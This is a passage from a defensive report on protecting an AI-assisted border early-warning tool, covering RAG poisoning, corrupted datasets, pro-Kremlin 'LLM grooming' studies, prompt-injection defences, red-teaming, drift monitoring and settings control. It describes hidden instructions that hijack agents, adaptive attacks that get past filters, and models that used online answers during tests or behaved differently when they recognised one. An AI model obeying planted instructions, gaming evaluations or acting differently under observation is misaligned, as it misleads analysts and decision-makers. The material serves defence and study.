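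Ranking does little to keep out documents that a rival has written to rank highly. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, which Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024, attackers added five texts for each target question to collections of millions. Each text closely matched the question and supported a false answer, and the language models gave that answer about 90% of the time. The models received only five texts per question, so all five might have been planted.

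The attackers knew the questions in advance, which is realistic for a warning tool because it probably runs much the same queries about the same places every morning. Retrieving twenty passages instead of five would leave room for genuine reports. Allowing only one passage from each origin would help more, if the software correctly grouped the copies when it ingested them.

### Research agents and corrupted datasets

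Stronger models don't necessarily notice false data. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested three AI agents that do research: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers corrupted copies of real public datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of driverless cars. They invented rows, changed values and added misleading descriptions, but included no hidden instructions. For each subject, one copy contradicted the original finding and another exaggerated it.

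They put the copies on four data-sharing platforms, in private storage that looked public to the agents. Each agent then received a research question that didn't mention any dataset. To keep the test fair, one researcher corrupted the data and another wrote the questions.

In 223 of 450 runs, the agent used the false results without any caveat. The agents downloaded the corrupted dataset in 84% of runs but noticed a problem in only 27 runs. They fully identified it as manipulation in four of those and attributed it to poor methods or reporting errors in the other 23. Gemini accepted the false results most often (62% of its runs), followed by Claude (55%) and Codex (31%). False results that contradicted the truth worked about as well as those that exaggerated it.

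A longer question that asked for critical analysis reduced false conclusions from 61% of runs to 27%. This was partly luck, because the agents downloaded the corrupted dataset less often but were no better at recognising it. Finding the original dataset did not always help either, because some agents criticised it using objections that the researchers had written into the corrupted dataset's description.

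One of the original datasets ended in 2018 and another in 2021, so the researchers made up data for the later years. A rival could likewise add six invented months of quiet on the border to a public record of armed clashes and post the result as an update. The agency would be tempted to use it because a warning tool needs recent data. The agency should download datasets only from the original publisher and compare each new version with the previous one.

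Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences. Telling the agent to behave like a rigorous and sceptical scientist still left 17% of runs with false results and no caveat. Adding an audit reduced this to none of 150 runs, although the true rate could still be about 2%. The audit had five parts:

- look for credible papers that cite the dataset
- check how many people use it
- look for odd statistics
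- compare it with related datasets
- consider whether someone has manipulated it

With the audit, agents flagged the corrupted data in 77% of runs and wrongly advised against genuine datasets in three cases. Disagreement with related datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by odd statistics. The three agents tended to catch different fakes, so treating a dataset as suspect if any of them flagged it raised detection by another 19 percentage points.

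These are good results for a defence that consists only of written instructions, but the researchers hadn't designed the fakes to pass the audit. A state could publish several false datasets that agree with one another, avoid odd statistics and pay for downloads. For a remote border, there may be no related dataset to compare with a suspect one.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence language models through planted articles is the Pravda network, nearly 300 pro-Kremlin websites that present themselves as news outlets. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and 6.3 million in 2025. NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) concluded that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots and that ten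 leading ones repeated its false claims 33% of the time.

According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested the chatbots on 15 false claims and asked about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots rebutted the claim in 48% of the 450 responses and gave no real answer in 18%.

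Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to four chatbots and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the claim. Of all the answers, 8% (34) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support a false claim. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

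Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. Alyukov and colleagues attributed them to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, and saw little evidence of successful manipulation. However, a state can use a data void to manipulate a model. It can find one, or create one by silencing local reporters, and then supply the only articles on the subject. The researchers acknowledged that some data voids may be artificial.

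Studies in 2026 have clarified the issue but not settled it. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises the largest, which tested five models on 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of answers matched Kremlin narratives, even for questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

The Global Disinformation Index chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of their answers, though often with a caveat. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%.

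*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined language models' answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states far more often than answers in English or Latvian. Most of those citations were to overt Russian state media and institutions, and only 1% were to the Pravda network. They were most common on well-documented subjects, which suggests that data voids don't fully explain them. The answers were generally factual, however, and a model can cite a state outlet without repeating false claims.

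| Study | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false Pravda claims, asked in three ways | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions about Kremlin claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |
| Global Disinformation Index | Contested claims with little coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, some with caveats |
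| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's 2026 election | 18,263 | 35% cited hostile-state sources in Russian, 10% in English, 4% in Latvian |

*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), NewsGuard's May 2026 audit, found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical users. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. In one case, Claude confirmed that the French magazine Le Point had run a story it never published, and cited a Pravda site as evidence. A warning tool could avoid that mistake by checking the magazine's own website for the story.

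InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study by Demos, a British think tank, of about 3,000 chatbot answers. About one in six supported or amplified claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will retrieve it.

The studies' results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different kinds of answers. Ten of the 13 questions that Alyukov and colleagues asked were narrow, so narrow questions alone don't explain the high rates. The Global Disinformation Index selected subjects that mainstream outlets barely covered, and it also counted answers that repeated a claim with a caveat. Counting only answers that presented the claim as true would reduce its rates to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. A warning tool is used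 for narrow questions about small places, often with local-language sources, when the neighbour may have silenced independent media. The data-void results are a better guide to that situation, so the low averages should not reassure an agency much.

One of the researchers' data-void questions, whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, could have come from a warning tool. Russian state media had falsely reported the village's capture. In eight answers, Mistral sometimes stated the capture as fact and at least once found no evidence for it. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. An agency can require this kind of attribution, ask important questions several times and send conflicting answers to an analyst.

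Blocking known propaganda sites does not reliably keep their claims out of a model's answers. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which almost eliminated them from its search results. But the number of answers that agreed with the sites' claims was similar with and without the list, at 10 out of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims. A warning tool also needs to know what the neighbour's government is announcing, so labelling state media is better than blocking it.

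### Filters and training against hidden instructions

*INFUSE* (2026) tested models from several families against hidden instructions and judged that 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded. The attacks also disrupted ordinary work. GPT-4o mini completed 77.5% of its tasks when its material contained no hidden instruction, but 62.6% when it did.

A filter is the easiest defence to add. It checks each document before the agent reads it and removes or blocks text that looks like an instruction. Many filters perform well against a fixed list of attacks, but a rival has no reason to use only those attacks.

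*AutoDojo* (2026) used a language model to rewrite hidden instructions until they got past a particular defence, which took a small number of attempts. It tested ten defences, including filters, warnings in the agent's prompt and restrictions on the system around the model. Five had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but only one of those, Progent, withstood the rewritten attacks.

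Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by who gave them. The agency's rules come first, then the user's request, and instructions in a retrieved document have no authority. But the model learns to resist the kinds of attack it has practised on, and may not resist others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) addresses this with a related method called RETA. A simulated attacker earns a higher score for producing more varied attacks, while the defending model learns to check whether each instruction it finds serves the user's task. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time against one model trained with RETA and 3.75% against another.

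Those rates are low for a single attempt, but planting web pages is cheap. If each planted page independently had a 2.92% chance of success, a rival that planted 100 would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9708^100). Real attempts aren't independent, and *AutoDojo* found that some tasks were much easier to attack than others. The agency therefore needs to know the success rate for its own task and what a single success would let the rival do.

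### Keeping untrusted text away from the part that acts

Some designs limit what a hidden instruction can do, on the assumption that one will eventually get through. Progent does this with rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model. A rule might let an agent send messages only to three named colleagues. If the model tries to send one to anyone else, the software blocks it.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such defense, Progent, in three simulated settings. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a workplace chat system, 19% in banking and never in an office workspace. With it, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and a state could try many more.

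With Progent, the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack and needed about 15 times as many calls to language models. The share of tasks completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in the chat system and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the workspace.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates reading from planning more strictly. One language model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted documents, and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads the documents and returns the information the program needs, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against a set of rules before every action. A hidden instruction can change what the second model returns, but it can't add a step to the program.

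*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove hidden instructions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completed under attack.

| Defence | Llama: attacks succeeded | Llama: tasks completed | GPT-4o mini: attacks succeeded | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
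| None | 25% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 35% | 12.5% | 75% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 25% | 5% | 32.5% |

CaMeL stopped the most attacks, but with GPT-4o mini it reduced the agent's usefulness by more than half. PromptArmor did not reduce usefulness, although a filter can perform much worse when an attacker adapts to it. The differences between the two defenses on Llama could be due to chance, since the percentages appear to be based on only about 40 cases each. GPT-4o mini and Llama are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so an agency should repeat the comparison with the model it plans to use.

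The loss of usefulness may matter less for a warning tool than for an office assistant. An assistant often has to read an email before it can work out what to do next, which is hard for a planner that isn't allowed to see the email. Producing a daily warning takes the same steps each time, so people can write that program once, check it and leave it unchanged.

### An agent that drafts a daily warning

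Suppose the agency with the contested border wants an agent to read 200 foreign news articles each night and draft a one-page warning by morning. It could divide the work as follows.

| Part | May read | May write | May trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | The approved list of sources | A log of every step | The reader, scorer and drafter, in that order |
| Reader (language model) | One article at a time | A form with the place, date, type of event and quantity | Nothing |
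| Scorer (small model) | Completed forms | A risk score from 0 to 1 | An alert to analysts at 0.5 or above |
| Drafter (language model) | Completed forms and the score | A one-page draft | Nothing |
| Analyst | Everything, including the original articles | The final warning | Sending the warning |

The reader processes each article with no memory of earlier ones. It has to choose the place and type of event from fixed lists, because a free-text field could pass a hidden instruction to the drafter. If the draft needs a quotation, ordinary software can copy it from the article after the drafter has finished. No language model can change the alert threshold, delete an article or contact anyone outside the agency.

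Suppose the neighbour hides an instruction in an article for any AI system to send the night's files to an outside address. The model reading the article may try to comply, but the attack fails even if it does, because the model has no way to send anything and the form has no place for an address.

A different hidden line might tell the reader to record the field hospital as flood relief. "Disaster relief" is a permitted choice on the form, so the software accepts it. The scorer then produces 0.42 instead of 0.58, and no alert goes out. The drafter falsely writes that there are no signs of preparation for casualties, even though every part of the system has stayed within its permissions.

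*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) measured this weakness with attacks that left the agent's task unchanged but manipulated a decision within it. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five language models. Restricting which tools the agent could use reduced the success rate only to 15.4%, because most of the attacks used the expected tools and changed the values passing through them.

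A filter also let some attacks through. It cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks on the agent's objective, but the rate was still 9.5% for attacks on how the agent interpreted what it observed and 12.1% for attacks on its picture of the current situation. These last two kinds of attack target most of a warning tool's job, which is to observe events and describe the current situation.

Separation still limits the damage. If one model read all 200 articles in a single prompt, one hidden line could distort its account of every article. When the reader handles them one at a time, the line can falsify only the form for its own article, so it is usually no more powerful than an ordinary false story, which the neighbour could have published instead.

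The exception is a hidden instruction attached to somebody else's genuine report. The neighbour might post one as a reader's comment below a genuine story about the hospital, and so remove real evidence from the score. The collection software should therefore keep only the article, without comments or advertisements. A simple program can also search each original article for words such as "field hospital" or "reservists" in the local language. If it finds them but the form records nothing alarming, the article goes to an analyst. The neighbour can't easily defeat this check by posting comments, because the reporter's words are still in the article.

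Neither measure helps if the article itself claims that the tents are for flood victims, because the reader would correctly record a false claim in the form. The agency can add a field for who made the claim, so that the draft attributes the flood-relief explanation to a provincial official instead of stating it as fact. The analyst then knows to check whether there was a flood.

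## Testing the defences before and during use

Nearly all the evidence for these defences comes from other people's systems, so an agency has to attack its own tool to find out how well they protect it. The agency with the contested border could begin by replaying past crises to see how the tool performs when nobody interferes, then add staged deceptions to the same replays. A red team, specialists who play the rival, would then attack everything from the collection software to the final alert. After each change of model, source or setting, the agency would repeat the tests that the change could affect.

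### Replaying past crises

In a replay, testers give the tool the reports that were available on each day before a known crisis, in the order they arrived, and record its daily score. They need a frozen archive, because news sites correct old stories and a page updated after an invasion can give away the outcome. The archive should keep the rumours and false reports of the time, since the tool will have to handle similar ones in future.

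The agency should replay build-ups that ended peacefully, such as Egypt's in the spring of 1973, as well as those that led to war, such as Egypt's that October, because a tool that always raised the alarm would get a perfect score if every replay ended in war. There are no social media posts or commercial satellite images for cases that old, so the agency can use them to test only its small scoring model, with indicators that people have coded by hand. Recent crises suit the tool better, but there are few of them, and Balakrishnan and colleagues note that in some regions nobody may have collected the data.

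A small number of cases proves little. A tool that gives timely warning of all 20 attacks in the replays could still miss up to about 14% of attacks in general, because a tool with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20). Even this estimate assumes that the next attack will resemble earlier ones, and a state planning a surprise will try to make it different.

The language model's training data may also include what happened. A model trained on text written after February 2022 may give a high score because it has memorised accounts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If it has internet access, it may also look up the answer. When CAISI tested models on 40 hacking puzzles, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had used an online solution and one in which OpenAI's o3 had done so.

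Running the replay on a closed network prevents lookups but doesn't erase what the model learned in training. The agency can test for this prior learning by giving the model only the country and date. If the model rates Ukraine as far riskier in February 2022 than in February 2021, it is probably drawing on its training data, and the agency shouldn't count that replay. Changing the names and dates may help, although a capable model can still identify a famous war. The safest cases are crises that began after the model's training data ended. For the small scoring model, the agency can remove the crisis from the training records and retrain before each replay.

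Recent language models also often recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently, so good results are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

The agency should set its pass marks before the first test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the tool achieves. The pass marks for the border tool might look like this.

| Measure | Nobody interfering | Under attack |
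|---|---|---|
| False alarms | At most 1 a month | At most 2 a month |
| Missed warnings | At most 2 in 20 replays | At most 4 in 20 replays |
| Time from alert to attack | At least 72 hours | At least 48 hours |
| Time to notice tampering | Not applicable | At most 24 hours |

An alert that comes too late for the government to act should count as a missed warning. The time to notice tampering runs from the attacker's first change until an analyst or monitoring program reports it. If that takes three days, a warning given two days before an event is of little use.

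These figures are illustrative. A government that can respond with a small step, such as cancelling leave, can accept more false alarms than one whose only option is mobilisation. The pass marks also have to allow for small samples, because a tool that missed 30% of attacks would still miss no more than 4 out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

### Staging deceptions

Testers can run each replay again with a deception added and everything else unchanged, so any difference in the score comes from the deception. In a replay of the lead-up to a real attack, they might delete half of the local reports and add twenty accounts that describe the build-up as an exercise. In a replay of a quiet month, they might add a field hospital and some convoy videos. To test the effect of repeated exercises, they can insert nine peaceful build-ups, retrain the scoring model as usual and see how it scores the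 tenth.

The earlier requirement was that twenty false accounts shouldn't move the score by more than 0.1. Suppose they lower it from 0.55 to 0.47 on the day before an attack. The tool meets the requirement, but the score falls below the alert threshold of 0.5, so nobody receives a warning. The agency should therefore check whether the accounts change the alert, as well as how far they move the score.

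Attacks using text and images can be simulated on a computer, but decoys need a field test. The Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, where decoy guns misled AI-assisted targeting, is a useful model, and Defense One recommends putting real and fake targets in every major US exercise. The border agency could ask its country's army to set up one working field hospital and one empty one, then buy pictures of both from its usual satellite company. This would show whether the tool can tell them apart, at least when the country's own army builds the decoy.

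The neighbour's best methods are secret, so no test can include all of them. The agency may know about some from its spies but be unable to tell its contractors. Staff with the right clearances could write test scenarios based on these methods and give the testers only the altered reports, although a clever tester might still work out the method.

Testers should keep staged stories in a closed copy of the feed, because publishing them on the web might mislead journalists and other governments' tools. When the agency needs to test the live system, a named officer should hold a list of the fake items and be able to stop any resulting alert before it reaches a minister.

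### Measuring what the screen catches

Replays with planted items also show how well the screen at ingestion works. Suppose the tool collects a million items a day, of which 100 are planted, and the screen catches 90% of the planted items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Analysts would receive 90 planted items and 9,999 items that were not planted, so only about 0.9% of the flagged items would be planted. At a minute each, checking all 10,089 would take about 168 hours a day, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

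Raising the threshold for a flag makes the queue manageable but lets more planted items through. The first row below is the original example and the other two show plausible results of stricter settings.

| Threshold | Planted items caught | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are planted | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 of 100 | 9,999 (1%) | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Medium | 70 of 100 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 6.5% | 18 hours |
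| High | 40 of 100 | 100 (0.01%) | 29% | 2.3 hours |

At the high threshold, 60 planted items reach the model every day. They may matter less if they are copies of a few stories and the software has grouped them by origin, because catching one copy would expose the others. The agency can also keep the low threshold but have analysts read only the flagged items that would noticeably change the risk score, leaving irrelevant ones, such as a planted football result, for later.

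To measure wrongful flags, the agency needs a sample of items that analysts have confirmed as genuine. It should report the rate for each type of source, because the average can hide a serious problem. Suppose the sample contains 1,900 articles from established media and 100 videos from residents near the border, and the screen flags 5 articles and 15 videos. It has flagged 1% of the sample but 15% of the videos, and such videos may be the first evidence of an attack.

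### What government programmes have tested

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has run two relevant programmes. The older one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), concentrated on altered inputs, whereas TrojAI, run by a separate agency, IARPA, looked for backdoors. According to DARPA's *GARD*, most existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the programme aimed to protect against broad categories of attack. One such category is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes image software misidentify an object. DARPA official Matt Turek gave the example of a sticker that might make the software mistake a tank for a school bus.

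DARPA's GARD programme produced a testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a dataset for studying printed patches in real scenes. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Turek called the programme's defences state of the art and said that DARPA had passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. Neither DARPA's summary nor Turek's account gives success rates, so they don't show how much protection a buyer would get.

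Some of GARD's tests were also easier to control than real deception. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes the seventh evaluation, in which GARD added patches digitally to simulated scenes. The paper's researchers instead placed patches inside the simulated world, where the weather and nearby objects affected how the patches looked. An agency could use GARD's tools to test the part of a warning tool that reads satellite images, but they would be of little use for testing its response to planted news stories.

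DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test complete systems in the field. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". A rival could also attack a system's surroundings, sensors, data links or training process.

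DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets out two nine-month exercises. A red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in the first and to stop drones from completing their missions in the second. Each exercise has four one-week experiments, starting with a baseline in which the team uses only existing methods. The team receives no passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters in advance.

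DARPA plans to score the red team with this formula:

ARTE = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the share of the system's normal performance that remains after the attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are weights. Higher scores are better for the red team, and the target is a 40% improvement on the baseline by the end of each exercise.

The choice of weights can determine whether a damaging attack scores higher than doing nothing. With weights of 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost, an attack that halves performance but takes the maximum time and money scores 1 / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 1.43. Doing nothing, which takes no time or money, scores 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the attack scores 1.82 and doing nothing scores 1.11. An agency that borrowed this formula should give time and cost little weight, because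 a state may spend years preparing to defeat a warning tool.

SABER has yet to provide evidence on how well defences work, as DARPA appears to have published no results so far. DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May. If the 24-month schedule began in February, the first exercise will run until about February 2027. The programme covers only models that interpret data, such as object detectors, and excludes generative models, such as the language models in a warning tool.

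The Pentagon has published some findings from a test of language models for medical use. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models for summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). This shows that staff who know the work can help to find problems in a tool, but not how often a hostile state would succeed in manipulating one. No government appears to have published a red-team exercise on an intelligence warning tool.

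### Designing the red team

SABER's rule against advance access makes a test more realistic, but a red team might spend its whole month failing to break in and never test the model. A rival could get in after two years of trying. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan to partly address this by giving the team different amounts of information about the system and comparing the results.

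The border agency could have two teams try to manipulate the tool. An outside team would start with only public information. An inside team would receive the model, the settings and the list of sources on the first day, as if a spy had already copied them. If only the inside team succeeds, protecting those files will make the tool somewhat safer. If the outside team succeeds, the agency shouldn't rely on the tool yet.

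Both teams should try to make the decision-maker receive a wrong or late warning. They could do this by changing the alert threshold or delaying a message, without making the model produce a strange answer. The agency will need permission before the teams attack a supplier's systems. The section on checking a warning covers how analysts react to the teams' actions.

Red teams also have to design attacks for the specific tool they are testing. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that used hidden instructions to try to take over an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model on one set of office tasks and tried them on another. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three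 other simulated settings, so a rival may not need to know exactly how an agency uses its model.

That model dates from 2024, but newer ones are vulnerable too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, although some were much harder to hijack than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. A rival could therefore practise on a robust public model, and the agency's red team should do the same.

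A red team may fail to find a flaw because its methods are weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check for attacks on image classifiers, in which testers alter the classifier so that a successful attack certainly exists, then see whether their method finds it. The original tests of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this check. An agency can do something similar by putting a known flaw in a copy of its tool without telling the red team.

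Some defences may take too many resources to test against an adaptive attacker. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which tests combinations of defences for language models, names the one defence it did not test this way for that reason. The agency's test reports should also name any such defences, because a low success rate for old attacks could otherwise look like proof of safety.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

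Suppose the red team plants 300 hidden instructions and they all fail. If each had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the agency can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives about the same answer. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 failures with no successes.

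Even a 1% success rate for attacks may be too high. If an attacker planted 100 pages and each had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.99^100). To be 95% confident that the chance of any of the 100 pages working was below 5%, the red team would need to see about 5,800 attacks fail in a row.

The calculation also applies only to attacks like those the team tried. It treats the 300 attempts as a random sample of what the rival might do, but nobody can draw such a sample, and a rival will look for attacks the team left out. If the 300 attempts are rewordings of one trick, they are closer to a single test than to 300 separate ones. When CAISI's red team developed new attacks, the success rate rose from 11% to 81% without any change to the model.

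Repeating an attack can reveal weaknesses that a single attempt misses. When CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If the chance of success had been an independent 57% on every attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have included a success, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The agency should therefore record results for each kind of attack. It should also record the harm each could cause, since an attack that suppresses an alert once in 200 attempts may be worse than one that adds a false sentence to every draft.

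### Testing again after a change

If the agency changes the language model, it needs to repeat all the tests, because a new model can behave differently in every part of the system. Changing the alert threshold takes much less work, because the agency can check the new threshold against scores from earlier replays in minutes. When the agency adds a source, it should measure the screen's errors on that source and try planting stories through it. When it adds a defence, the red team should test the system again, with full knowledge of how the defence works.

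Engineers who keep adjusting the tool until it passes the same 20 replays may only be fitting it to those cases. The agency could hold back five for a final check, although this leaves fewer for finding faults. It should also keep those five secret from suppliers, who could otherwise train their models on them, even by accident.

### Watching for drift in live use

Drift is a change over time in the material a tool receives or in how that material relates to what the tool is meant to predict. The agency can detect it by tracking the number of items from each source, the share that the screen flags and the share that mention each indicator, and comparing these figures with their normal ranges.

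Suppose the border tool usually collects 4,000 items a day from the neighbour's side and the number suddenly drops to 900. The neighbour may have told local media to stop publishing, an intruder may be deleting items, or the largest news site may have changed its layout so that the collector now saves empty pages. Any of these could lower the risk score, and the score alone won't show which one happened.

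The agency can narrow down the cause of an unexpected change in the tool's scores by keeping a reference set of, say, 200 old reports on a separate system and having the tool rescore them every night. If these scores change and nobody has approved a change to the tool, something has altered the model, the software or the settings. Unchanged scores make it more likely that the cause is in the incoming material. An intruder who recognised the 200 reports could leave their scores alone, so the agency should draw them from a larger secret pool. The set also won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the reports contains the trigger.

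| What the agency sees | Possible cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scores change | Tampering, or an update nobody recorded | Hashes of the model and settings |
| Items arrive but disappear from storage | Tampering or a software fault | Collection logs on a separate system |
| Saved pages are empty, but the site looks normal to people | A broken collector, or a site that blocks it | The same page through another connection |
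| Many sites really have stopped publishing | Censorship, a power cut or fighting | Satellite images and people who know the area |

The speed of a change in a warning tool's scores is a poor guide to its cause, although a common rule of thumb treats gradual changes as natural drift and abrupt ones as signs of a possible attack. A sudden change may be the start of a war, and a patient rival can tilt the scores by 0.01 a month. An agency that compares each month's reference scores only with the previous month's may never notice such a tilt, so it should also compare them with the scores from the day it approved the tool. With an allowed change of 0.05, it would then notice a tilt of 0.01 a month in the sixth month.

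That comparison would also detect a retrained model that had learned to treat build-ups as routine after many exercises. Someone would then have to decide whether the lower scores were justified, because the reference set can't show that.

If 3,100 items are missing, the tool should display "insufficient data" for the province while staff investigate, instead of a lower risk score. It should also alert an analyst to the gap, because an army about to attack has good reason to stop people near its border from posting what they see.

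## Protecting settings, outputs and records, and restoring a compromised tool

A tool can calculate the right score from the right reports and still fail to warn decision-makers if an intruder or insider changes the result before it reaches them. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that an attacker with network access will often find this kind of interference more practical than the mathematical attacks on models that researchers usually study. The attacker might slow the system down, flood it with false alarms or make it less accurate.

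### Changing a finished warning

Suppose the border tool gives a province a score of 0.58, above the alert threshold of 0.5. The table shows five ways to change what happens next.

| Change | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered threshold | 0.5 becomes 0.6, so no alert goes out | A daily comparison with the approved settings |
| Edited summary | "Preparing for casualties" becomes "holding an exercise" | A signed copy of the original draft |
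| Suppressed message | The alert leaves the tool but never arrives | A gap in the message numbers |
| Forged alert | A message reports 0.81 for a quiet province | A missing or invalid signature |
| Falsified dashboard | The screen shows 0.31 while the database holds 0.58 | A second screen that gets the score another way |

The nightly rescoring of old reports would miss an altered threshold, because every score would still be correct. The agency should also record which of those reports would trigger an alert.

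### Who can change a setting

About thirty employees and contractors can change the border tool's settings. If each had an independent 1% chance of working for the neighbour or having had a password stolen by it, the chance of at least one of them being compromised would be 26% (1 − 0.99^30). If only four people could propose a change and one of three others had to approve it, the neighbour would need someone from each group, and the chance of that would be about 0.1%. The real figure would be higher, because one phishing campaign could catch people in both groups and a busy approver may accept whatever a colleague sends.

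NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other agencies, recommends two-person control over access to a model's parameters. For settings, it recommends access controls, a record of every change and monitoring for unauthorised changes, but doesn't mention two-person control for them. A warning tool's alert threshold should also have two-person control, because changing it can stop the tool from issuing alerts.

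Approvers need to see what a change would do. The software could apply the new threshold to the past year's scores and list every alert it would have suppressed. The tool should also reject any settings file that lacks both people's digital signatures. Otherwise, a database administrator could bypass approval by editing the file directly.

Two-person approval can delay an urgent change, so the agency could let one duty officer lower the alert threshold for 24 hours but require two people to raise it. A corrupt officer could then cause a false alarm, but would find it harder to hide an attack.

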